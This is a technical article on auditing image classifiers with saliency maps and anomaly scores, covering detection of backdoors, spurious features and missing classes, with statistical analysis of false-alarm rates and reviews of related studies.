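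These worst-case results show that a method can fail on some model in the class, but not how often it fails on networks that people actually train. They also don't rule out other approaches. The plain gradient is not complete, and it would distinguish the three networks above, though only for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than a more elaborate attribution method. For example, an auditor can test whether the tag matters by covering it in many X-rays and seeing how the predictions change.

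## Comparing a suspect model with normally trained ones

Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights produce somewhat different saliency maps for the same photograph. An odd-looking map therefore proves little until the auditor knows how much the maps of normal networks vary. The auditor can measure this variation by training several reference models, then check whether the suspect's maps fall outside their range. Denain and Steinhardt's 2022 study is based on this comparison.

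They worked with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and trained 12 reference models on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. They compared these with 24 anomalous models of seven kinds. Ten had stark defects from training on noisy, adversarially altered or restyled images. The other 14 had subtle defects. Six had backdoors, four had trained on images with a printed class number, three had never seen one of the classes, and one had trained on photographs with blurred faces.

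For each network, they made caricatures and four kinds of saliency map: integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. For each method, they gave every network the same photograph and measured how much the resulting pictures differed.

### The anomaly score

For a photograph $x$, let $d_x(f, g)$ be the visual distance between the pictures that a method produces for networks $f$ and $g$. The anomaly score weighs the suspect's distance from the references against the spread among the references themselves. In simplified form, with reference models $g_1, \dots, g_n$, it is

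$$A_x(f) = \frac{\text{average of } d_x(f, g_i) \text{ over all references}}{\text{average of } d_x(g_i, g_j) \text{ over all pairs of references}}$$

A score near 1 means that the suspect differs from the references about as much as they differ from one another. The denominator corrects for photographs whose maps vary in any network. It affects averages over photographs and comparisons between them, but not how the networks rank on a single photograph, where it is the same for every network.

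An example with invented distances compares a suspect model with three references, A, B and C, on two photographs. On the first photograph, the distances are 0.20 between A and B, 0.24 between A and C, and 0.22 between B and C, an average of 0.22. On the second, they are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55, an average of 0.55. The suspect's average distance from the references is 0.33 on the first photograph and 0.60 on the second.

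| Network | Average distance, photo 1 | Score, photo 1 | Average distance, photo 2 | Score, photo 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.220 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.210 | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.230 | 1.05 | 0.575 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Suspect | 0.330 | 1.50 | 0.600 | 1.09 | 1.30 |

The suspect's average score of 1.30 is higher than that of any reference, so the suspect counts as anomalous. The scores also suggest investigating the first photograph, where the suspect's map is much more unusual. Its map is further from the references on the second photograph in absolute terms, but the maps of normal networks also differ from one another there.

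In this table, each reference's average covers only the other two references. If it also included the reference's zero distance from itself, the scores of A, B and C would drop by a third, to between 0.64 and 0.70. A normal fourth network would then score around 1 and look anomalous. With 12 references the drop is a twelfth, or about 8%, which could still exceed the normal variation between networks when scores are averaged over many photographs. Code for this test should therefore leave out the self-comparison.

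### Detection on ordinary photographs

For the detection test, Denain and Steinhardt sampled 50 photographs from ImageNet. A method detected a defective network if the network's anomaly score over these photographs was higher than the scores of all 12 references. Nearly all the stark defects showed up. Results for the subtle ones depended heavily on the method, as a comparison of caricatures with integrated gradients shows:

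| Subtle defect | Networks | Detected with caricatures | Detected with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Spurious feature | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the other three methods detected the missing-class or blurred-face networks either.

Caricatures revealed all six backdoors, although none of the 50 photographs contained a trigger. The caricatures therefore could not have shown the trigger itself, and must have looked unusual because training with a backdoor had changed how the network represents ordinary photographs. An auditor would learn that something is wrong with the network, but not what the trigger looks like or which class it produces.

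Integrated gradients showed the opposite pattern, detecting all four spurious-feature networks but only one backdoor. If the class number always appeared in the same part of the picture, the method may have detected these networks because they stayed sensitive to that part even when no number was there. One of the four successes is less impressive, because low validation accuracy alone would have revealed the network trained with a number on every image.

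The failure on missing classes is partly due to the choice of photographs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 50 random photographs have only about a 5% chance of including a Welsh springer spaniel. The test therefore measured whether leaving out spaniels had changed the network's saliency maps for other classes. Any change was apparently no larger than a new random seed would cause.

Much the same applies to the network trained on blurred faces. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) reports that blurring faces in both the training and test images lowered ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy only from 75.5% to 75.0%. The losses were concentrated in objects that people hold or wear near the face. Averaged over all the networks in the study, top-5 accuracy fell by 8.93 percentage points for harmonicas and 8.71 for masks. Only 216 of the 1,000 classes have faces in more than a quarter of their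 images, so a random sample of 50 contains few photographs on which this defect could matter.

An auditor could instead sample images from every class and look for the classes with the highest anomaly scores. The sample would then include the affected images, but their maps might not look unusual. Denain and Steinhardt examined whether they do in their localisation test.

### How often a normal network would fail

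Much of the difficulty of this kind of test comes from training randomness. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the gradients of image classifiers vary considerably with the random initialisation. The amount of noise differed between methods, but Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and others could all attribute a prediction to qualitatively different parts of the image depending on the training run. An auditor with only one reference model therefore cannot tell whether a difference between its maps and the suspect model's comes from a defect or from training randomness. She needs several reference models, and the more their maps vary, the larger a defect's effect on the maps must be to stand out.

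Twelve references allow only a rough test. If the suspect is normal, its score is as likely as any other to be the highest of the 13, so it will score higher than all 12 references one time in 13, a false alarm rate of 7.7%. No threshold based only on the ranking can give a lower rate. An auditor needs 19 references to reduce the rate to 5%, and 99 to reduce it to 1%.

If six more normal networks joined the 12 references, one of the six would have the highest score of all 18 a third of the time. The single backdoor in the table that integrated gradients revealed is therefore weak evidence that the method can detect backdoors at all. The single spurious-feature network detected with caricatures is also weak evidence, because at least one of four normal networks would score higher than all 12 references a quarter of the time.

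The complete successes are much harder to explain by chance. If the ranking were random, a given six networks out of 18 would take the top six places once in 18,564 times, and a given four out of 16 would take the top four once in 1,820 times. Even after allowing for the number of methods and defects in the study, caricatures detected a real difference in the networks with backdoors, and integrated gradients detected one in those with spurious features.

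Running several methods and acting on any alarm makes false alarms more common. With five methods that err independently, a normal network would set off at least one alarm 33% of the time. The true figure should be lower because the methods overlap (Guided Grad-CAM is a product of two of the others). Still, an auditor can't tell in advance whether she is looking for a backdoor or a spurious feature, so she would be tempted to run both caricatures and integrated gradients, which would expose her to false alarms from both.

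The simplest check is to train a thirteenth normal network and test it as if it were a suspect. Denain and Steinhardt report no such control, but the missing-class and blurred-face networks can partly stand in for one because they are so nearly normal. If these four networks behaved exactly like normal ones, each method would have a 75% chance of raising no alarm on any of them, and five independent methods would have about a 24% chance of raising none at all. The methods raised no alarms on these networks, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of about one in 13. This is also evidence against the self-comparison error described above, which would probably have caused at least some of them to be flagged.

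Using more reference models requires more training. In the 2021 face-blurring study, each training run took one to seven days on a machine with one to six graphics processors. Hardware has improved since, and a small medical classifier takes much less compute to train than an ImageNet network, so the extra training may be acceptable for some audits. Getting access to the training data is often harder than training the models.

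### Differences in training recipe

The one in 13 figure also assumes that a normal suspect was trained in the same way as the references. A suspect with no defect could still have maps outside the references' range because of other differences in training, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or how the images were cropped.

This weakens some of the results on stark defects, because several of those networks came from other researchers' training pipelines. Adversarial training is the clearest case. At each step, the procedure alters the training images slightly, within a limit $\varepsilon$, in whatever way most increases the network's error. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) lists the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained with various limits:

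| Limit $\varepsilon$ on the alteration | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 75.80% |
| 0.01 | 75.68% |
| 0.1 | 74.78% |
| 1 | 70.43% |
| 3 | 62.83% |
| 5 | 56.13% |

Denain and Steinhardt count the network with a limit of 0.01 among the stark defects, but it is only 0.12 percentage points less accurate than the normally trained one, so by their own definition it is closer to a subtle defect. If a method distinguishes this network from the 12 references, it may have detected a slight effect of adversarial training, or just differences in how another laboratory trains its networks.

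Scoring the normally trained network in the $\varepsilon = 0$ row against the 12 references would show how much of the difference comes from the pipeline. If it also beat all 12, the results for the adversarially trained networks should be given less weight. The objection is weak for networks trained with large limits, which are visibly less accurate and whose maps we would expect to differ anyway.

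In a real audit, the main problem is likely to be matching the suspect model's training recipe. A hospital that buys a classifier rarely receives the seller's training code, and may not get the data either. It could train reference models with a range of plausible recipes, so that harmless differences between recipes count as normal variation, but this wider variation would make small defects harder to detect.

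### The choice of distance

Everything so far depends on how one measures the distance between two pictures. The code for the study, which js-d published as *auditing-vis*, uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS feeds both pictures to a separate network trained to classify photographs and compares the resulting activations. It tracks human judgements of similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does. The code lets the user run the analysis with more than one such network.

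Researchers designed LPIPS for photographs, so it may not suit heat maps. Like most such measures, it also averages over the whole picture. The Grad-CAM map of a standard ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells, and a hospital tag might fill one of them. If the suspect's map differs from the references' only in that cell, random differences elsewhere can hide the change, because it covers only about 2% of the area. A map can therefore get a low anomaly score even when it has a bright cell that a person might notice straight away.

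*Quantifying Explainability with Multi Scale Gaussian Mixture Models* (2024) proposes a distance measure designed for saliency maps. It approximates each map by a mixture of smooth, bell-shaped blobs and computes the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two mixtures, which is roughly the effort of moving the brightness in one map until it matches the other. It repeats this at several spatial scales and takes a weighted sum of the results.

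Suppose two maps each contain one small spot of the same size, and the spots don't overlap. A pixel-by-pixel comparison gives the same distance whether the spots are two cells apart or ten, but the 2-Wasserstein distance is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second. This would help with a network that relies on a tag in the corner when normal networks rely on the joint in the middle. It would help less if the suspect network used the same area as normal networks for a different reason.

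Researchers can test another distance on this problem without training new networks, because Denain and Steinhardt have published the weights of all 36 networks, along with the photographs, visualisations and anomaly scores. The archive dates from June 2022, and they revised the paper in May 2023, so anyone recomputing the results should compare them with the right version. In an audit, it is sensible to choose the distance before examining the suspect model and to report whether the verdict changes under a different distance.

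### Telling affected images from ordinary ones

In the localisation test, Denain and Steinhardt gave each defective network 40 images that should bring out its defect and 40 that should not. For a backdoor, the first group contained the trigger, and for a missing class, it consisted of photographs of that class. They gave every image an anomaly score and computed the AUROC, which here is the share of the 1,600 possible pairs, with one image from each group, in which the affected image scores higher. The test doesn't require the map to mark the trigger within an image, which other experiments have tested separately.

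For backdoors, the four attribution methods had AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00. Results for spurious features were mixed. For missing classes, only 2 of 33 combinations of network and visualisation exceeded 0.7.

The backdoor figures come from the current version of the paper. Older citations can be misleading because, in the abstract of the first version, Denain and Steinhardt gave images with a backdoor trigger as an example of inputs that the methods generally failed to distinguish. In the revised abstract, they replaced this example with images containing a spurious cue.

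With so few images, an AUROC some way from 0.5 can arise by chance. If a score carries no information, the standard error for $m$ affected and $n$ ordinary images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m + n + 1}{12\,mn}} = \sqrt{\frac{81}{12 \times 40 \times 40}} \approx 0.065$$

About 95% of uninformative results should fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5, or between 0.37 and 0.63. Denain and Steinhardt treat 0.4 to 0.6 as the range of chance, which is a little narrow, since roughly one uninformative result in eight would fall outside it. For instance, an AUROC of 0.62 for a spurious feature is outside their range but should not count as a success.

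The same calculation suggests that the two better missing-class results are real. A useless score would exceed 0.7 only about once in 1,000 tests, so even one such result among 33 tests would be surprising. But an AUROC just above 0.7 has little practical use, because the ordinary image still scores higher in nearly three out of ten pairs.

Even the backdoor results need caution, because half the test images contained a trigger, and triggers would presumably be rare in use. Suppose 10 images in 10,000 contain one, and the anomaly scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.94. A threshold that flags 5% of the ordinary images would catch about seven of the ten triggered ones and raise about 500 false alarms. An auditor could still find this useful, since it leaves about 507 images to check instead of 10,000. With an AUROC of 1.00, there would be hardly any false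 alarms.

Denain and Steinhardt attribute the failure on missing classes to the features that classes share. A network trained without Welsh springer spaniels has still learned to detect ears, muzzles and spotted coats from other dogs. Given a picture of a spaniel, it responds to the same parts as a normal network does but assigns the wrong label. Its saliency map therefore looks normal, much as the maps of mislabelled birds and dogs did in the earlier experiment.

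Research on anomaly detection without saliency maps has a similar problem. Researchers often test an anomaly detector by leaving one class out of the normal data and checking whether images from that class receive high anomaly scores. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) show that this method can fail when the left-out class overlaps with the normal ones in the representation the detector uses. The scores may then distinguish the left-out images no better than chance, or even be lower for them than for normal images. They found this on three image collections, including a subset of ImageNet, and could predict it from how much the left-out class mixed with its neighbours.

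Reversed scores can mislead auditors. An AUROC of 0.28 is as far from chance as one of 0.72, so in principle it carries information, but an auditor can use it only if she knows that low scores are the suspicious ones. Ascárate and colleagues found that the right direction can depend on which class is missing, and an auditor who needs the test doesn't know which class that is.

### How much a changed prediction explains

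The maps in this study explain whichever class the network predicts. On an image with a trigger, the suspect model predicts the backdoor's target class and the reference models mostly predict the true one, so their maps explain different classes. A Grad-CAM map for "goldfish" will usually differ from one for "church" on the same photograph, even if neither highlights the trigger. The high AUROCs for backdoors could come largely from this difference in predicted class.

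If so, the auditor hardly needs the maps, because she can compare the predictions directly. Suppose she flags every image on which the suspect and the majority of the references disagree. On triggered images they would disagree nearly always. Say that they also disagree on 20% of ordinary images, since ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of ImageNet wrong. With ties counted as half, the AUROC of such a yes-or-no flag is

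$$\frac12 + \frac{p_{\text{affected}} - p_{\text{ordinary}}}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{1.0 - 0.2}{2} = 0.90$$

where each $p$ is the share of images flagged. The 20% is a guess, but it suggests that comparing predictions would do nearly as well as the saliency maps, at a fraction of the cost. Denain and Steinhardt's figures of 0.94 to 1.00 are only a modest improvement on that.

For missing classes, the comparison is less favourable to the maps. The suspect model can never predict "Welsh springer spaniel". If the reference models usually do, and the suspect disagrees with them on 80% of the spaniel photographs, the same formula gives 0.80, which would beat nearly all of the 33 results from visualisations. Here the maps still look normal even though the prediction changes on most of the affected images.

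A changed prediction is not enough to make a saliency map unusual. It also seems to matter whether the new class depends on different evidence. A backdoor usually switches the prediction to an unrelated class, whereas a network trained without spaniels probably classifies a spaniel as another breed of dog, using much the same pixels.

Such a switch can mean little, as the study of blurred faces shows. Networks trained on the original images were right about Eskimo dogs 50.8% of the time and Siberian huskies 46.3% of the time. For networks trained on blurred images, the figures were 38.0% and 63.2%. Most photographs of either breed contain no human face. The breeds look so alike that the choice between them is close to arbitrary, and training on blurred images happened to shift it towards huskies. Both sets of networks had the right answer among their top five guesses about equally often.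 Maps for the two breeds would presumably also be hard to tell apart.

This account does not easily explain the result for guided backpropagation. Its maps barely depend on the class, as earlier tests with cats and dogs showed, so a changed prediction should have had little effect on them. Its tendency to copy the outline of the image can't explain the result either. If it only copied, the suspect model's map of a triggered image would match the reference models' maps of that image, trigger included, and the AUROC would be about 0.5. The AUROC was at least 0.94, so the backdoor had probably changed how the earlier layers respond to the trigger. This is some evidence that the maps contain information beyond the prediction.

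Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, treat both the choice of which prediction to explain and the later processing of the maps as confounding factors when researchers compare attribution methods. An auditor can control for the choice of prediction by computing every network's map for the same class, such as the one most reference networks predict. If the triggered images still stand out, the difference can't come from comparing maps of different classes.

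This control could miss a trigger that works partly by lowering the score of the true class, because Grad-CAM discards negative evidence and a map for the true class may therefore not show the trigger. Repeating the comparison with the class that the suspect model predicts would be better. The reference models' maps would then show which regions normally count as evidence for that class, and the suspect's map would show which regions it relied on. The networks and photographs are already online, so someone could run both versions without training anything.

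### A deliberately easy test

Denain and Steinhardt defend the artificial set-up by saying that they built the test to be easy. The reference models match the suspect as closely as possible, and the localisation test supplies plenty of affected images. A real audit may have neither advantage, so a method that fails this test is unlikely to succeed there. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method would work in an audit, so they give more weight to the failures than to the successes.

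This is convincing for missing classes. The auditor had 12 nearly identical networks and 40 photographs of the missing class, and the visualisations still looked normal in almost every case. A realistic audit is unlikely to offer better conditions. The shared-features explanation also gives a reason to expect the same result elsewhere, at least when the missing class resembles others in the data.

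The failures on spurious features are less conclusive, because a single number for the distance between two pictures leaves out most of what a person would use. A person can work out what a bright spot over a printed number means, even if the spot is too small to affect the anomaly score. In that respect the test was harder than a real audit. But the score is calculated from 12 references, while a person gets tired and must decide from memory what a normal map looks like.

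The successes with backdoors also depend on resources an auditor may not have. Detecting a backdoor with caricatures requires reference models trained with the same recipe as the suspect model, and localising it requires images that contain the trigger. An auditor who has both can probably find the backdoor by comparing the models' predictions on those images, without computing any maps.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer architectures such as vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between every pair of patches. The detection results most need repeating, because they rest on six networks with backdoors and four with spurious features, all of one architecture. Shared features also occur outside convolutional networks, so there is less reason to expect a different result for missing classes.

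More recent work has tried to avoid the need for reference models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a small set of trusted examples instead. The method estimates how strongly the network's output on a new input is tied to its outputs on the trusted examples. It does this with influence functions, which measure how changes to the network's weights affect different outputs together. If the trusted examples can't account for the output, the network probably produced it by an abnormal mechanism, so the method flags the input.

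On BackdoorBench, a standard collection of backdoor attacks, Keenan and colleagues' method averaged a defence rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The rating rises when a defence stops the attack and falls when it loses accuracy on clean inputs. They also report preliminary success with adversarial inputs and distribution shift, and significant improvements over other methods on several kinds of backdoor in language models. The auditor needs the network's weights and a few inputs she trusts, but no second network. The method gives each input a score rather than producing a picture, so she can see which inputs to examine but has to work out for herself what they have in common.

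## Testing for a suspected spurious feature

An auditor who suspects a particular cue has an easier task than one who doesn't know what to look for. If the engineer with the knee X-rays hears that one hospital tags its images, she only needs to find out whether the network relies on the tag.

She can collect X-rays that carry the tag, or paste it onto X-rays that don't, and compute saliency maps for the class that the tag favours, even if the network predicts a different class. She then does the same with a network that she knows doesn't use the tag. She needs this comparison because the tag is a bright object with sharp edges, which some methods would highlight whatever the network had learned.

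The choice of images and class follows the advice of Adebayo and colleagues (2022). In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also suggest that, before examining the real network, the auditor train a few networks that can only succeed by using a known feature, and check that her chosen method highlights it. Without this check, a map that doesn't highlight the tag could mean either that the network ignores the tag or that the method misses it.

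### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in their training photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They computed saliency maps with 15 methods and used SSIM to compare each one with two versions of the correct map.

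The strict version is a mask that is white over the background and black over the animal. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it. The relaxed version multiplies this mask by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed version, and the researchers concluded that the methods can identify a spurious background.

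The relaxed scores are inflated because the method being tested supplies part of the ground truth. A method that always produced a black map would score a perfect 1. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, had the highest relaxed score, 0.98, but scored only 0.075 against the strict mask, so its maps were probably dark nearly everywhere. The strict scores are more informative, although neither version includes a score for a network that ignores backgrounds.

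Zhou and colleagues also object to the strict mask. They found that a network trained on these pictures can be highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. Such a network has learned to use the backgrounds but doesn't necessarily ignore the animals, so a map that highlights a dog may be correct. Even a network that used only the background might respond to the dog's outline, because the shape of the gap in the background is good evidence of a dog.

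### Tags and stripes

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: sorting X-rays of hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. They planted three cues (a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background), each in the training images of a single class. For hands, that class was pre-puberty. They trained five networks of each kind from different random seeds.

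They first checked which networks really used a cue. They took images that the network did not assign to the favoured class, added the cue and counted how many predictions switched to that class. With $\hat y$ for the predicted class and $j$ for the favoured one, this gives

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat y(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

If adding the tag switches the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 880 of 1,000 X-rays, the score is 0.88. The study counted networks scoring above 0.85 as relying on the cue, and those scoring below 0.1 for every cue and every class as normal. It left out the networks in between, so it doesn't show what the maps look like when a network relies only partly on a cue, which may well be common in practice.

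For an auditor who already suspects a particular cue, this score is arguably a better test than any saliency map, because it takes little compute, needs no second network and is easy to interpret. Maps are more useful when the auditor can't convincingly add or remove the cue, as with the look of a particular scanner's images, or when she wants to know whether the network responds to the tag itself or to something beside it.

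Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps with SSIM. The known-cue measure compares the map of a tagged image, from a network that relies on the tag, with a mask that is black except for the tag. Two false-alarm measures use a normal network's map of a tagged image. One compares it with the other network's map, the other with the mask. The unknown-cue measure compares the two networks' maps of an untagged image. These are the results for the tag in the bone-age task:

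| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm, between networks | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Known-cue scores of 0.65 to 0.81 look like a success, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do attribute importance to a visible cue when the auditor knows about it. But the same methods scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same mask on networks that ignore the tag. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first shows how much of the match depends on the network actually using the tag:

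| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Dog breeds | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The differences are small outside the bone-age task. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better on networks that didn't use it than on networks that did. An auditor who looked only at the known-cue score of 0.71 in that task would have thought the method was working.

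Some of this must come from how SSIM works. It averages over small patches of the image, and a patch that is dark in both the map and the mask scores close to 1. If the tag covers 2% of the picture, an entirely black map would score about 0.98 without highlighting anything. The known-cue score therefore depends on how dark a map is away from the tag as well as how bright it is on the tag. The study doesn't show how many tags a person would have seen highlighted, which an auditor might care about more.

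### Why guided backpropagation comes first twice

Guided backpropagation had the highest known-cue score in all three tasks, but also the highest false-alarm scores by both measures. Both results are probably due to how its maps behave. As the randomisation tests showed, they depend little on the later layers and tend to reproduce sharp details of the input. Printed letters on an X-ray are very sharp, so the method highlights the tag for almost any network. It also leaves smooth areas dark, which improves the match with a mostly black mask.

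In the bone-age task, the two networks' maps of a tagged X-ray were fairly similar (a between-network false-alarm score of 0.68), although only one network used the tag. On untagged X-rays the figure was 0.75. By either measure, the maps differed much less between the networks than those of the other three methods did.

The method is of some use here, since its match with the mask rose by 0.20 when the network relied on the tag. To see that rise, an auditor would need to compare the suspect network's map with the normal network's. With the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the two networks' bone-age maps were also more alike on tagged images (0.51 to 0.55) than on untagged ones (0.35 to 0.39), presumably because the tag shows up to some extent in both maps. Adebayo and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the methods are more prone to raise false alarms than to reveal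 a defect when the cue is absent.

### Images that lack the cue

The unknown-cue measure is meant for an auditor who has no tagged images. If a network that relies on the tag and a normal network produce much the same maps of untagged images, the maps will not show her that the first relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail in this situation.

The scores support this claim less clearly than the paper's wording suggests. For every method except guided backpropagation, the bone-age scores were 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. The two kinds of network therefore produced quite different maps even without a tag. An auditor would again need to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ to tell whether this difference is a sign of the defect.

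The appendix gives no such baseline, though the researchers could have produced one without further training. The five normal networks make ten pairs, which could have been compared with the 25 pairs of one normal and one tag-reliant network.

Other work on medical images gives a rough idea of how much maps normally vary between separately trained networks. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) compares maps from two training runs of the same vision transformer on chest X-rays. The average SSIM ranged from 0.12 for Grad-CAM to 0.71 for a method based on the network's attention weights. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) also reports considerable differences between the maps of two separately trained convolutional networks, for every method it shows. Scores of 0.35 to 0.39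 would be unremarkable for two normal networks in that setting. However, the 2023 figures are for different methods and a different kind of network, so they can't replace the missing comparison.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to the 2022 study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argue that the natural question is whether anything could use the maps to distinguish networks that rely on the cue from those that don't. To test this, they trained a classifier network to predict from a map whether the network that the map explains relied on the cue. The score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

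For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each, using images it had not seen. This design provides the missing baseline, because the classifier can only succeed if the difference between the two groups is larger than the variation within them.

The images came from two collections of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole picture. With integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy was as follows:

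| Image | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured class, with cue | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Favoured class, no cue | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Other class, with cue | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Other class, no cue | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

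On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right, even on images with neither the cue nor the favoured class. Cardozo and colleagues found nothing in those maps that would alert a person. This fits Denain and Steinhardt's result from the same year, in which integrated gradients flagged all four of their spurious-feature networks on ordinary photographs.

The weaker results on dSprites may come from the method's baseline. Those images are white shapes on black, so an empty corner scores zero against the usual black baseline and can't show up in the saliency map. In 3dshapes it could, because the backgrounds are coloured. Cardozo and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but changing the baseline could test it.

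They also ran the 2022 measures on the same maps. For the corner square on 3dshapes, the unknown-cue score was 0.83. Under the 2022 interpretation, similarity this high means the defect would go unnoticed, but the classifier recognised it every time. When they replaced the maps with pure noise, the unknown-cue score was 0.996, almost the same as the 0.991 for artificial maps designed to be ideal, while the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.51.

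The high score for noise is surprising, since Adebayo and colleagues measured an SSIM of almost zero between random images. The likely reason is the constant $C_2$ in the SSIM formula. When the variances of two maps are tiny compared with $C_2$, the score approaches 1 whatever the maps contain. SSIM figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies scaled their maps the same way.

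The reply shows that the maps contain more information than the 2022 measures detected. This is of limited help to an auditor, because the classifier was trained on maps from 70 networks that relied on exactly this cue. The cue was unknown only in the sense that some test images lacked it. An auditor who can train those networks already knows what to look for, and could instead add the cue to some images and count how many predictions change. The experiment also doesn't show whether a classifier trained on tags would recognise a network that relies on stripes.

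### A marker in the corner

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) includes a small experiment that is convenient to work through, partly because the book comes with runnable code. Birchfield says in the preface that an AI model wrote the book from online course notes. The experiment uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs. One network learned to tell cats from cars on 300 ordinary photographs of each. Another learned from the same photographs, but with a white 5 by 5 pixel square in the top left corner of every car photograph.

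| Network | Accuracy, clean test images | Accuracy, marked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with markers on cars | 63.0% | 98.0% |

Birchfield measured how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the marker's 25 pixels, rather than computing SSIM. A point chosen at random would land there about 2.4% of the time.

| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
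|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with markers on cars | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with markers on cars | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The test on marked images is a small-scale version of the whole procedure, with a suspected cue, images that contain it and a normal network for comparison. The two networks are very easy to tell apart. There are none of the false alarms found in the 2022 study, which may be because the brightest point is a more direct measure than SSIM. The case may also just be easy, because it has two classes, tiny images and a marker that is always in the same place.

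The last row is more surprising because the maps highlighted an empty corner. We should expect this from the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity, because brightening that corner would make the picture look more like a marked car.

Grad-CAM needs a different explanation because it adds up patterns that are present. Birchfield suggests that averaging the gradient over a whole feature map smooths out noise, and that the network's internal processing stays tied to that spot. Zhou and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a network can use the absence of a cue as evidence. Here an empty corner means "cat". The accuracy figures fit this reading. If half the clean test images were cats and the network got every cat right, it recognised only 26% of the unmarked cars and classified the rest as cats. A map for "cat" that highlights the empty corner would then be correct.

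A more mundane possibility is an edge effect. Convolutional networks usually pad the image's border with zeros, so their layers respond differently in corners than elsewhere. The zeros in the first row of the table are evidence against a general preference for that corner, but Birchfield gives no figure for the normal network on clean images. Training another network with the marker at the bottom right would help to distinguish an edge effect from a learned cue, because the edge effect should stay in the top left corner while the cue should move with the marker. Comparing the maps for "cat" and "car" on the same clean image would also help, because if an empty corner is evidence for "cat", only the map for "cat" should be bright there.

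The result means that an auditor can sometimes use images without the cue to find where it would have been. This works only if the cue has a fixed position. She would still have to work out why an empty corner matters, and might easily dismiss it as noise. Zhou and colleagues found that saliency maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so the 92% for Grad-CAM may be unusually high.

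### Cues that are hard to see

A heat map shows where in an image a network responds, but the viewer has to work out what it responds to. If the spurious feature is a tag, the viewer can usually guess, but if it is a blurred background or a slight change of colour, the map could highlight exactly the right area and still look as if the network were responding to the scenery.

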